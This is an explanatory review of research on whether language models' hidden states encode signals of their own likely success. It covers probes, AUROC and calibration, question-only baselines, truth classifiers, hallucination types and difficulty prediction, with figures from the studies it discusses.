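# Metacognitive signals inside language models, and whether they can be exploited

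## What a metacognitive signal is, and what it means to encode one

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when a student senses that she has studied a chapter enough, or a quiz contestant feels sure he knows an answer before he can recall it. The psychologist John Flavell pioneered the idea in the 1970s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may do something similar. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce each token. Some of those numbers predict whether the model's answer will be right. It is much less clear whether the model is thereby monitoring itself, whether its behaviour depends on this information, and whether anyone can use it.

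A metacognitive signal is information inside a model that tracks the state or likely success of the model's own processing. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no clear definition of metacognition for language models. It notes that many papers use the term for little more than reflecting on an output and then revising it. Psychologists use the term more strictly.

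### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into two levels. The object level carries out mental tasks, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta-level contains a model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the reverse flow, through which the meta-level starts, continues or stops a process. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone. Either can exist without the other, and one of their diagrams shows a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but cannot control it.

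Monitoring can also be inaccurate even when it drives control. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students studied items at their own pace, with instructions to continue until they were certain they would recall every one. On the later test, they recalled 49% of the items. The students had used their own judgment to decide when to stop, and that judgment was far too optimistic.

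People make several such judgments at different times. An ease-of-learning judgment comes before study and predicts which items will be hard. A feeling of knowing concerns an answer that a person cannot recall but expects to recognise. A confidence judgment comes after the person has answered. According to Nelson and Narens, ease of learning and feeling of knowing do not correlate highly, so they may not share a single underlying source. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) translates these theories into algorithms for language models but contains no experiments. It similarly distinguishes experiences of difficulty, which guide the choice of a strategy, from evaluative experiences, which concern how an attempt has gone.

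A judgment of difficulty need not be about oneself. Someone who knows that most people find the capital of Chad harder to name than the capital of France can predict other people's results, or their own, without looking inward. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, measured how much looking inward helps. They gave 168 undergraduates general-information questions, had each student rank the questions they had failed by how likely they were to recognise the answer, and then tested the student on those questions. They compared each student's own ranking with two others, one based on the share of other people who had recalled each answer and one based on other people's average feeling of knowing.

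Their correlations can be converted into the probability that, of two items, the one ranked higher also comes out better on the test. Chance is 0.5. The students' own feelings reached 0.64, other people's feelings 0.56, and plain difficulty 0.69. (The advantage of difficulty over the students' own feelings was statistically significant on the two recognition tests, and absent or negligible on a relearning test and a perceptual one.) So the students had information about themselves that other people's feelings lacked, but how hard each question was for everyone predicted their results better still. Question difficulty could also explain why a signal predicts a language model's success. To show privileged access, meaning information about a model that its own states give and an outside observer cannot get as well, part of what is needed is a signal that predicts success better than difficulty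 does.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called a hidden state for each token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model often used in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token question produces 1,600 hidden states before the model writes anything. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position.

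Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The hidden state at the end of the prompt, called the pre-generation activation, can therefore contain whatever the model has computed from the question, but not the results of the random sampling that later selects the model's words.

Nobody can read a meaning off 4,096 numbers by eye. Researchers use a probe, a small classifier or regression which they train to predict some property from hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is linear:

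p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps w·h + b to p, a number between 0 and 1. For a toy example with h = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and p is about 0.73. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and p rises as h moves in that direction.

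To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves the hidden state from one layer and position for each, and labels it 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A fitting procedure then finds the w and b that raise p for the right answers and lower it for the wrong ones. The important score is the one on questions outside the training set, because with 4,096 weights and only 500 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

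All this requires access to the model's internals. The companies behind the strongest commercial models rarely give outsiders that access, so most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Scoring a signal

A probe's output is a score, and there are two quite separate ways for a score to be good.

One way to judge a signal is by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers, scored 0.7 and 0.2. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one makes four pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give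 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The other is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. About 70% of the answers that score about 0.7 should be correct. The four scores above have an average of 0.6, but only half the answers are right, so the scores are slightly overconfident. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.75, because the order would not change, but it would lower the average to 0.3 and make the scores badly underconfident. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Deciding which answers to check first requires a good ranking, while calibration matters when someone relies on the number itself, as a doctor might when reading "70% sure".

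Psychologists apply the ranking idea to a subject's confidence in its own answers. Type-2 sensitivity is how well that confidence separates the subject's correct answers from its wrong ones, while type 1 refers to performance on the task itself. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend distinguishing sensitivity from bias, the general tendency to be confident. They also point out that sensitivity rises when the task gets easier, even if the subject's self-knowledge has not improved. They prefer meta-d′, the level of task performance at which an ideal judge of its own answers would produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by actual task performance, d′, gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost before the confidence rating.

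Their measures also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that changes in confidence come from inside the subject. Researchers mostly test language models on sets that mix easy and hard questions, and the mixture alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about towns, getting 450 of the 500 on famous towns right and 50 of the 500 on obscure ones. If we score every famous-town question 1 and every obscure-town question 0, without looking at the model, a right answer outranks a wrong one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and ties in another 18%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90.

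A probe that reaches 0.90 on these questions may be detecting only how famous the subject of each question is. A study therefore needs a question-only baseline, a predictor that uses the question but no information about the model's attempt to answer it. The baseline could use question length, topic or the subject's popularity, which are all easy to measure.

Within-problem evaluation tests whether a score separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect the result. A probe on the pre-generation activation gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, or chance, on this test because the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and therefore the score, is the same for every attempt. At best, such a probe can predict the success rate, which is the share of sampled answers to a question that are correct.

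### What a successful probe shows

Baselines address one confound, the question itself. The probe is a second confound because it also learns, so a good score may come more from what the probe learned than from the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. A grammar probe, for example, might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so the probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy.

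*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to using random fixed tags, because they make a rather trivial task that a pure memoriser solves best and that looks nothing like language. Researchers also disagree about whether simple probes are better. Belinkov (2021) reviews both positions in *Probing Classifiers*. Some researchers want the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there, while others want probes that are both accurate and simple. A failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing, because the hidden state may encode it in a form that no single direction captures.

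Controls also work for metacognitive signals, provided they target the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the task's answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between state and label. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting something besides position.

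Even a probe that passes every such test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues deleted information about grammatical features from a model's hidden states and measured how much its performance suffered. A probe's accuracy on a feature was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result from comparing networks of different sizes. The smaller networks did their main task as well as the larger ones, but probes recovered less from them about properties the task did not require. The larger networks evidently carried information they did not need, and hidden states with thousands of entries have plenty of room for it.

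"Encode" has a weak sense and a strong one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's account, in which a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must in principle be able to be wrong about the property. The paper drops the third condition because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within a particular domain. A probe can test whether a pattern carries the information, but not whether the system uses it.

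Testing whether the model uses the signal requires an intervention. In steering, a researcher picks a direction v, often the probe's w, and replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer while the model runs, where α sets the strength. If the model then declines more questions or states lower confidence, and a random vector of the same length doesn't cause the same change, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour. However, a large α can push hidden states to values the model never produces by itself, and the effect is then weak evidence of how the model normally works.

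### Four claims in one sentence

*Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises one line of earlier research as showing that "internal representations naturally encode meta-cognitive signals". "Naturally" suggests that ordinary training produces the signals without being designed to. According to the paper, later methods use metacognition to adjust a model's reasoning, decide when it should call a tool or repair a failed document search, but they rely on inherent signals without explicitly optimising them. The paper's own method trains models on the uncertainty in their output tokens.

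That summary combines four claims: the signal is decodable, meaning a probe can recover it from hidden states; it is about the model and not just about the question; the model uses it; and it is exploitable, meaning that acting on it gives better results than not using it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, as the town questions can show.

Suppose a probe on the pre-generation activation reaches an AUROC of 0.90, and the famous-or-obscure rule does equally well. Then the signal is decodable, but we don't yet have a reason to think it is about the model.

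In a different version of this case, the probe picks out most of the 50 obscure towns that this model gets right. Neither the wording of the questions nor another model's hidden states allow anyone to do the same, so the probe has found information about this model. But when researchers steer along the probe's direction or delete it, the model keeps naming towns in the same confident tone and never declines a question. The model contains the signal but does not use it, and Nelson and Narens's spy is a fair picture of this situation.

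In another version of the example, steering the signal down makes the model reply that it does not know, and steering it up makes the model answer, so the model now uses the signal. A developer tries to exploit the signal by sending every question with a low probe score to a search engine. The probe adds nothing, because the model was already declining exactly those questions, and the developer could have used its refusals to decide which ones to search.

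However, a later claim can hold without the earlier ones. In the second case, the model ignored its signal, but the developer's search engine would have helped a great deal because nothing in the model's replies marked the wrong answers. Even in the first case, sending all 500 obscure-town questions to a search engine would raise the number of right answers, though this would require only a list of famous towns and no metacognition.

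## Whether the model knows a fact

Suppose someone asks a language model when the writer A. A. Milne was born, and it answers 1892 instead of the correct year, 1882. Whether the model "knows" Milne's birth year can mean several things, and researchers often don't distinguish between them.

Truth is a property of a statement. "A. A. Milne was born in 1882" is true whoever writes it, so a researcher can feed the sentence to a model and look for signs of truth in the hidden states without asking it a question. Correctness is a property of the answer the model has just given, which in this case is wrong. Whether the model could answer at all depends on both the question and the model, and the natural measure is the success rate. If the model writes 1882 in 20 out of 30 samples, its success rate is two thirds, even though this answer was wrong.

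### Judging an answer and predicting one

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) built one measure of whether an answer is correct and another of whether a model can answer the question. They worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and tested the company's own models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers' measure of correctness is P(True). They sampled an answer from the model, put it into a new prompt with the question, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). Computing it requires access to the output probabilities, but no training or access to hidden states.

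Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly sat near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped more on short answers than on code and maths word problems. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

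P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model can answer it. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output head learned to predict the label at the last token of the question, so its ideal score is the model's success rate on that question. Because the researchers trained the whole model along with the head, P(IK) is not a probe. It shows what a model can learn to predict about its own answers, which may be more than its hidden states contained before that training.

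On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) separated the questions the model mostly got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. With training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a story-completion task and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. P(IK) was often poorly calibrated outside trivia.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained it on questions alone. So P(IK) did not depend only on how obscure a question sounds.

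A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. If asked for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random is right about three times in four. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to the researcher Owain Evans.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested whether P(IK) was specific to the model by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. One model's P(IK) averaged 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only the other got right. For the other model, the figures were 0.48 and 0.41. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, as expected, but the gaps were small, and P(IK) may in large part have tracked how hard each question is for any model.

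### Truth classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a statement's truth can be detected from a model's hidden states. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and saved hidden states from five of the 32 layers. They then trained a small neural network on five topics to tell the true statements from the false ones, and tested it on a sixth so that it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one subject.

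The title claims more than this method can show. A model isn't lying when a researcher types a false sentence into its prompt, and the classifier can be accurate by detecting any feature the true statements happen to share.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier only on affirmative statements, and cites the conclusion that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not beyond it. A classifier that detected only whether a city and a country belong together, for example, would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. But it would also label "Paris is not the capital of France" true, because that sentence contains the same association. *Truth is Universal* examines whether models have one general direction for truth or several narrow ones, such as one for affirmative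 statements and another for negated ones.

Rewording a statement may also make truth probes less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests the probes on transformed versions of statements and measures how unusual each version is by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. The paper concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

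In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models write themselves, rather than ready-made statements. They found that information about correctness is concentrated at the tokens of the exact answer. In a reply such as "Milne was born in 1892, in London", a probe works best on the tokens of "1892" and can miss much of the signal if it reads only the end of the sentence. However, probes trained on one task often failed on others, and they concluded that models have several kinds of truthfulness signal rather than a universal one.

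In one experiment, researchers sampled many answers to each question and used a probe of the model's hidden states to choose among them. On some questions, the model nearly always wrote a wrong answer, but the probe selected a right one that appeared occasionally. The hidden states therefore contained information that the model's usual answer did not reflect. The comparison slightly favours the probe, since it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

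### Predicting success from the question

A probe on the pre-generation activation can test whether an unmodified model already contains a prediction of its own success. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one for each of six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on TriviaQA with random sampling switched off and saved the hidden state at the last token of every question. They then averaged the states for the questions that the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong:

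w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|, where μ = (μ_right + μ_wrong) / 2

The vector w points from the average "wrong" state to the average "right" state. A new question gets a positive score if its hidden state h lies on the "right" side of the midpoint μ. The method needs little data because it only needs two averages, and it performed as well with 2,560 questions as with the full 48,540.

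The researchers chose one layer per model on a separate part of TriviaQA, usually a layer between the middle and the end. They then applied the trivia direction, without retraining, to other datasets. As a question-only baseline, they converted the text of each question into numbers with an OpenAI embedding model and trained a classifier on the same trivia questions. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

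| Test questions | Correctness direction | Question-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, and a non-linear version of the baseline beat the direction for all six, so hidden states weren't needed to match the direction's performance there. The direction did better on new subjects, beating the baseline for every model on people and cities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence of a signal of the model's own competence that isn't in the wording of the question.

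The transfer shows that the direction captures more than trivia topics. But models tend to do better on famous people and large cities, and the study had no baseline that measured fame directly, such as page views or population. A direction that tracks how well known a subject is might transfer just as well. The choice of training data also mattered a great deal. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that each partly reflects cues specific to its own questions.

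The direction failed on GSM8K, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. The AUROC rose to between 0.55 and 0.68 when the researchers chose the layer that worked best on GSM8K, an advantage the method would not have on a new task. The direction scored well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone are not the obstacle. Word problems take several steps, and predicting success on them may require a different signal from predicting whether the model will recall a fact.

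Sometimes a model replied that it did not know, even though the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that drew this reply clustered at the low end of the direction, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may also measure confidence. Among the questions that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's birth years had some of the highest scores. A. A. Milne's birth year, which the model gave as 1892, had one of the highest scores among the questions it got wrong.

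### Errors that look like recall

Milne is famous and the model had plenty of material about him, and the probe gave the question a high score even though the answer was wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such errors are to be expected.

The argument starts from how models recall facts. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers assemble stored information about Obama at the tokens of his name. The middle layers carry this to the last token, and the late layers extract an answer from it. Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text, so the model associates them strongly. That association can produce the answer "Chicago", which is right if the question is where Obama began his political career but wrong if it is where he was born. If the internal process is the same in both cases, the hidden states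 will be similar too, and a probe will have little information for telling the right answer from the wrong one.

An obscure person's name, such as Brenda Johnston in the paper's example, triggers no strong association. The model still fills in a plausible city, perhaps Portland, but by a different process that a probe can recognise. A hallucination is a plausible but false output, and Cheang and colleagues call errors like Chicago associated hallucinations and errors like Portland unassociated hallucinations.

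The test of this argument used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Errors were classified by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to later tokens and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

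The researchers then measured how well several scores separated correct answers from each type of error. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
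| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated errors. In both models, the probes caught errors about people on whom the model had stored little information, but missed many of the errors about people on whom it had stored a lot. Page views alone reached 0.87 on the unassociated errors, close to the famous-or-obscure rule for towns. The answer's probability doesn't help detect associated errors either, because a strong association also raises that probability. Liu and colleagues cite a related finding by Simhi and colleagues that high-certainty hallucinations occur consistently across models and tasks.

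An ordinary test set can hide this weakness. About 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors were unassociated. If a single probe matched both of the last-token figures, its AUROC on the natural mixture would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89. A reader who saw only that number would think the probe worked well on errors in general. The mixture also changes with the subject's popularity. Among the least viewed people, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that probes tend to miss.

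Associated errors resemble recall partly by definition, because Cheang and colleagues count an error as associated only if it depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does. They acknowledge this problem for attention, but reply that corrupting the hidden states at the name or at the last token, which played no part in the sorting, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because attention carries information from the name to the last token.

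The last-token probe also did better than chance on associated errors (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), while page views and answer probability did not. It therefore found some information about correctness beyond how well known the person is, but far too little to rely on. The data support the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. These probes seem to detect whether the model has something to recall, which is closer to whether it could answer than to whether this answer is right.

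The same difficulty arose in training. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. After equivalent training on associated errors, the figure was only 33%.

### When the training text is public

Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers usually cannot tell whether a model has read a given fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They created multiple-choice questions about facts in that text and compared them with questions about events after March 2025, which the models could not have seen.

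Ye and colleagues' results support the idea that models contain facts they fail to produce. For rare facts, they report 84% separability inside the model but only 54% in its answers, and the gap narrows in larger models. But the 30-point difference is not a count of hidden facts, because a trained probe and a multiple-choice test measure different things.

Across the three models, linear probes scored 71% to 83% on facts from the training text, but only 51% to 64% on later events. Probes that detect recall would explain this gap, but so could the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues had removed every later question that any of the models could answer correctly without seeing the options, so the remaining correct answers were probably in large part lucky guesses, which no probe could predict.

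Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were right, and report that these judgments were 83% accurate on trained content but at chance (49%) on unseen content. Those two figures match different model sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model judged 84% and 80% of its answers correctly on the two sets of trained facts, and 55% and 53% on the two sets of later events. But it had answered 83% and 80% of the trained questions correctly, so it would have done about as well by calling every answer right. The smallest model judged 28% and 34% of its answers correctly on the trained facts, slightly more than if it had called every answer wrong. These accuracies therefore give little evidence that either model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An AUROC for the same judgments would be a better test.

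## How hard the model will find a problem

The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found using trivia questions transferred poorly to GSM8K's word problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained probes on maths problems instead and reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78 on GSM8K, though they used different open-weight models from the trivia study. These probes probably detect something other than recall, and difficulty is the obvious candidate. But a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a particular model, or vice versa.

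### Two definitions of difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of the people who answer it. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used it to score 3,975 problems from American mathematics competitions. Later studies call this set AMC, after the best-known of the contests. The organisers publish the percentage of students who solved each problem, but stronger students enter the harder contests, so percentages from different contests are not comparable. IRT deals with this by modelling the chance that student u solves problem i:

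P = c_i + (1 − c_i) / (1 + e^(−(θ_u − b_i)))

Here θ_u is the student's ability, b_i is the problem's difficulty and c_i is the chance of guessing the answer. If c is 0.2, a student whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 60% chance of solving it, and a 42% chance of solving a problem one unit harder. Ding and colleagues rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A problem about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes scores 0.13, while one about the number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table scores 0.78.

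The natural measure of a problem's difficulty for a model is the success rate. It depends on both the model and the decoding policy, the rule that turns the model's output probabilities into an answer. Suppose the right answer is 64, and five samples give 64, 64, 48, 60 and 72. The estimated success rate is 2/5, or 0.4. A majority vote gets the problem right, because 64 is the most common answer. The samples also pass Pass@5, which requires at least one right answer in five. But greedy decoding, a single run with random sampling switched off, might well produce 48, so the same problem can be easy or hard depending on the policy.

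Five samples also make a coarse label, because the estimate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If the true success rate is 0.7, all five samples are right 17% of the time, and two or fewer are right 16% of the time. If an easier problem has a true rate of 0.9, five-sample labels put the two problems in the wrong order 10% of the time and tie them 24% of the time. Even a probe that predicted the true rates exactly would appear to make errors when scored against such labels. With 50 samples, the standard error at a true rate of 0.7 falls from 0.20 to 0.06.

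### Difficulty for people

Hidden states contain a good deal of information about how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models and scored them by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The best probe reached 0.88 on the AMC problems and 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. Probes generally scored higher on larger models. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, also recovered the difficulty levels in an annotated set of maths problems. Their probe predicted, on average, 2.7 for problems at level 3 and 9.6 for problems at level 9.

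Lugoloobi and Russell got only 0.58 on GSM8K, where Ding and colleagues had derived the difficulty scores from the results of thousands of language models. They concluded that models encode how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for language models. However, the datasets they compared differ in their problems as well as their labels. GSM8K consists entirely of grade-school word problems, and problems of similar difficulty are harder to rank than problems that range from easy ones to olympiad-style puzzles.

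The signal for human difficulty also carries over between languages. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. For each of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a separate probe for each language and layer. On new problems in the training language, the average Spearman correlation at the best layer was 0.80 to 0.85, depending on the model. On problems in a different language, it was 0.76 to 0.78.

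In Llama-3.1-8B, probes did best at about layer 30 of 32 when tested in the language they were trained on, and at about layer 16 when tested in other languages. Using the later layer for other languages lowered the correlation by 0.177, but using the earlier layer for the training language lowered it by only 0.014. Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form a language-independent estimate of difficulty, and that later layers refine it for the language in use.

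The evidence for the early signal is stronger than the evidence for the late one. The later layers improve prediction very little, and in Qwen3-8B own-language prediction peaks at about layer 14 of 36, less than halfway through the model. The transfer between languages may be partly explained by the numbers and formulas in maths problems, which translation usually leaves unchanged. The study has no text-only baseline to show how well these predict difficulty. Civelli and colleagues describe difficulty prediction as estimating how hard a task is "according to the model itself", but their labels come from students, so the results do not show whether the same problems were hard for the models.

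### The model's own success

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard problems are for humans with how often the model solves those same problems, which removes the flaw in the earlier comparison. They used two maths-trained Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. To estimate success rates, they drew 50 samples per problem from the Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run. Other parts of the study added a general Qwen model, two for coding and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and covered GSM8K, the harder MATH collection, the AIME competition and programming tasks.

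The probes read hidden states from the few formatting tokens that follow the question at the end of the prompt. The researchers used validation problems to choose the layer, token position and penalty on large weights, then tested each chosen probe once. For AMC, they used 640 problems for training, 160 for validation and 2,975 for testing.

They compared the linear probe with a small neural network that reads the same hidden states, and with two question-only baselines. One baseline was the number of words in the question. The other was TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. These are the ranges of Spearman correlation on AMC across the two Qwen models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B:

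| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Small neural network | 0.77–0.87 | 0.11–0.65 |
| TF-IDF | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

A probe can predict how hard a problem is for students much better than how often the model itself will solve it. Coarse labels explain some but not all of this gap for GPT-OSS-20B, because probes on both Qwen models still reached only 0.64 with 50 samples per problem.

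But a TF-IDF baseline, which uses only word frequencies, comes close to the probe on human difficulty, perhaps because the easier and harder contests use different vocabulary. The probe beats this baseline by 0.09 to 0.15 on human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 on the model's own success. The hidden states therefore improve more on word frequencies when the target is the model's own performance, even though the overall correlation is lower.

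Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the success probe and the human difficulty scores to predict which problems GPT-OSS-20B would get wrong by majority vote. The probe did better at every reasoning setting, so it was detecting something beyond human difficulty. It might still be detecting which problems are hard for language models in general, rather than for this model in particular.

TF-IDF ignores word order and was trained on only 640 problems, so it is a fairly weak baseline. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger one, a classifier built on the language model BERT. The task was to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve problems from three maths datasets with greedy decoding. The data had equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. Before the model had written anything, probes on its hidden states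 were right 60% to 76.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 69.1% for BERT. The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Each comparison used 1,000 test problems, so the smallest of these margins could easily be due to chance.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a predictor on the model's whole answer but used only its prediction for the end of the prompt. Their method borrows the idea of a value function from reinforcement learning. If s_t is the state after the model has written t tokens, its value V(s_t) is the expected quality of the finished answer:

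V(s_t) = γ · E[V(s_{t+1})] before the end, and V(s_T) = reward at the end

E is the average over the possible next tokens, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s_0) equals the success rate. A small neural network learns to estimate V from the last layer's hidden state. Training moves its estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next, and its final estimate towards the actual reward. For a new question, the network evaluates s_0 alone, so the model does not need to write an answer.

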